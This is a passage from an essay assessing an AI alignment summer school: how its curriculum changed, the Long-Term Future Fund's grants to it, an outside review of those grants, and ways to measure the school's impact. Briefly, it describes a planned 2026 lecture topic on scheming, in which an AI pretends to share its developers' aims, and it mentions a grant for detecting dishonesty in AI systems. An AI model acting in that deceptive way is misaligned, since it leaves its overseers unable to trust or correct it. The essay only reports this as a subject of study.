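The mathematics had changed less than the subject. The 2024 programme included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a reward to their choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. This is the same assumption about human error as in the maximum entropy method that Daniel Filan taught in 2018, applied to answers instead of paths. Filan's main warning applies too, because the reward still depends on how rational the developer assumes people to be. Someone who had followed those lectures would have had a head start on a technique that became central to the field.

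Bounded rationality, the topic of Daniel Braun's 2018 lecture, was back on the programme in 2025 as one of the "foundational frameworks", along with theories of agency. Victoria Krakovna lectured on side effects in 2018, but that subject isn't among the topics announced for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

The biggest change was in how many parties the organisers considered. The cooperative model taught in 2018 had one person and one AI. In 2024 the organisers asked what an AI should be aligned to when many people have a stake and many AI systems interact. By 2026 this had become a separate topic, "complex systems alignment", which included institutions and how to align a whole civilisation after AGI arrives.

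The 2026 organisers also planned to review how well each of the classical arguments for AI risk had held up against a decade of evidence. These included mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system whose goals differ from the ones it was trained on, and scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims.

The organisers kept the teaching current while the field changed almost completely, which is to their credit. But a later edition is poor evidence about the 2019 one, because a good school in 2025 needed different lecturers and material.

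### The fund's later grants

The fund paid towards at least three more schools. Its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $110,000 for Tomáš Gavenčiak to organise the 2022 school. The fund later made two more grants, for the 2024 and 2025 schools.

| School | Grant (USD) | Planned participants | Dollars per planned participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21,000 | not stated | – |
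| 2022 | 110,000 | 150 | 733 |
| 2024 | 160,000 | 130 | 1,231 |
| 2025 | 115,000 | 120 | 958 |

The four grants total $406,000, a little over 1% of all the money the fund gave out. The first grant was about a twentieth of that $406,000.

The figures in the last column are not the cost of teaching one student. The fund may have paid for the whole event in one year and part of it in another, with fees or other donors covering the rest. That alone could explain why the figure rose by two thirds between 2022 and 2024. The figures also exclude what students spent on their own travel and any time lecturers volunteered.

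The number of participants is also uncertain, because 120 was a target. The fund decided on the 2022 grant in March, two months before the school appeared in Astral Codex Ten. If 100 people had come that year instead of 120, the grant would have worked out at $1,150 each. In late June 2025, a month before the fifth school, the organisers still had places to fill and asked readers to spread the word. They also had extra money to help some participants with their costs.

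Even so, the school looks cheap beside some other events in the same payout report. The fund gave $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, to which the organisers planned to invite around 40 people. That is about $910 per person per day, compared with roughly $183 for the 2022 school. The comparison is rough, since half of the workshop's guests were alignment researchers travelling from the United States and Britain, and many of the Japanese guests were senior scientists.

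The fund explained its $110,000 grant in 2022 even less than it had explained the $21,000 one. The grant has one row in a table, with the recipient, the amount, the month and a description of the project. Most of the 327 grants in the report have similar entries, although this one was about three times the average size. The entry doesn't include what the managers had learned from the 2019 school, or whether they had asked about it.

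### What repeat funding shows

The fund had good reason to examine the school closely each time, because the fund was rejecting a growing share of applications. It accepted 37% of them between January 2022 and April 2023. In the eleven months to March 2024, it accepted 19%, or 159 out of 825 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

Competition had increased, and the managers also raised their bar at the end of 2022, when there was less money for long-term projects. Bergal and colleagues estimated that they wouldn't have made 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the new bar. Nobody has published whether the school's grant was in that 28%. But the fund paid for the 2024 and 2025 schools after the change, so those two grants are the stronger sign of confidence.

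The people who made these decisions were also mostly new. Of the 2018 committee's five members, only Oliver Habryka was still a permanent manager of the fund in 2023. The other 2023 managers had no earlier decision of their own to defend. They could also draw on several years of contact with people who had attended the school, whereas the first committee had less than four months.

It is less clear what the managers were confident about. They may have thought the school was well run, in the 2018 committee's sense, or they may have known of people who took up alignment because of it. A funder can keep paying for an event for years knowing only that it is well run. Asya Bergal, explaining another grant, wrote that retreats have "a strong track record of getting people more involved with this work", especially when participants meet professionals, but she gave no figures.

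### Sempere's review

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* is a 2021 review by Nuño Sempere, an outsider to the fund, who tried to assess how the grants from its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in the November 2018 round, suggested the review. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged the result against what one might have expected at the time. Sempere aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

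| Verdict | Grants | Money (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **803,650** |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), representing 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a funder that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. The rate depends heavily on how the six grants with very little information turned out. Without them, 11 of 17 grants (65%) did at least as well as expected. With them, the true rate could range from 48% if all six failed to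 74% if all six succeeded.

The school's grant was part of the November round, but any evaluation Sempere wrote of it is private. Sempere published only two example evaluations and withheld the rest, partly because a negative one might distress people who had taken a reasonable risk, and partly because a mistaken one could do them disproportionate harm. Some of the fund's managers read the private version, and some found it at least somewhat useful. They may have seen an outsider's opinion of the 2019 school before approving the 2022 grant.

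The two public examples give some idea of how the school might have fared. One was a $50,000 grant for a community hub in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the grant had kept the hub running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected. By that standard, the school might have done less well in 2021 than it would now, because it had held its second edition, as promised, but no third in the two summers that followed.

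The other example was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average audience had grown from about 20,000 views per video to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere added that the grant's real value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and that this was still uncertain and hard to measure. The school's effects are also hard to measure, and it doesn't have view counts.

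Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. That is encouraging for the school, whose organizers had run the same event the summer before, although the sample was small and Sempere didn't publish the breakdown. Sempere also learned not to assume that grantees with no trace online had achieved nothing, because some of them, when asked, turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or just hard to find. Likewise, the 2019 school may have produced more than its thin record shows.

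Grantees were also sending reviews of their projects to CEA at the time, and Sempere suggested using them to speed up evaluations. If Kulveit sent one, it would probably answer most of the basic questions about 2019.

### Recordings and careers

The school's most tangible product is a set of recorded lectures from earlier years, which the organisers pointed applicants to in 2026. People who never applied can watch them, and anyone can judge the teaching without knowing a participant. The recordings are weaker evidence of influence, since a lecture can be online for years without changing anyone's plans.

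Papers, collaborations and careers are much harder to trace to the school. Someone who heard a good lecture in Prague and wrote a paper two years later would have no reason to mention the school in a grant application. By contrast, SERI MATS, another programme in the 2023 payout report, paired new alignment researchers with mentors for eight weeks. The fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022 and within a year had made at least half a dozen further grants to people continuing work from the programme, including $167,480 to a team of four studying how to detect dishonesty in AI systems. Those researchers had a project and a mentor, so they naturally mentioned in their applications where the work began.

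A participant wrote *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, the most detailed eyewitness account of the first school, partly because the memories were already fading, and didn't know how much would remain in the long term. The same is probably true of most short courses. For many students, the more lasting benefit may have been the people they met, which no record of the programme would capture.

### What would have happened without the money?

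How much difference the grant made depends on what the organisers, and then the students, would have done without it, which even a complete list of successful alumni wouldn't show.

The organisers had held the 2018 school without the fund's help. Without the grant, they might have raised the $21,000 elsewhere in 2019, charged higher fees, or run a smaller event. They might also have given up, in which case the fund could claim some credit for every edition since. Nothing published shows which was most likely. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, noted in June 2023 that effective altruist funding had shrunk substantially since early 2022, so the organisers could probably have replaced the fund's money more easily in March 2022 than in 2024.

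Caleb Parikh, the manager who assessed the workshop in Japan, described a subtler version of this problem. He said an organisation with flexible money tends to ask funders to pay for its best project. If they agree, it can spend its own money on something less valuable, so the grant in effect pays for the lesser project. Parikh treated the workshop grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, partly for this reason and partly because of concerns about the company running it. How far the same discount would apply to the school depends on whether its organisers had other money they could have used, which the fund's published records don't cover.

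Many people who apply to a school on AI alignment are already interested in it, and some would join the field without attending. Suppose each of the 150 participants planned for 2022 had a one-in-five chance of doing so. On average 30 would join, but chance would typically move that number by about 5 in either direction, so counting alumni in the field could not show whether the school had persuaded two more.

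Yet two more people could have justified the cost. The grant would then have come to $55,000 per person, less than the $96,000 the fund gave one person later that year to spend a year retraining in alignment research. The school could easily be worth its grant even if its effect was too small to detect in one year's figures.

A better test would compare applicants the organisers narrowly rejected with those they accepted, by asking both groups some years later what they were working on. The two groups would have started with similar interests and abilities. This would work best over several editions, since a single year has too few people near the borderline. A school that still had places in late June, as in 2025, may also have rejected few suitable applicants. Asking participants what they would otherwise have done is easier, but people are not very good at judging this, and those who loved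 the school are the most likely to reply.

The school probably had the largest effect on students who were new to alignment. In 2025 the organisers said they particularly wanted to reach people with a strong technical background who might not know much about the subject. Such students had more to learn from four days of lectures than someone who had been reading about alignment for years, and were less likely to have joined the field otherwise. The number of them who came in any year would be a better measure of the school's value than total attendance.
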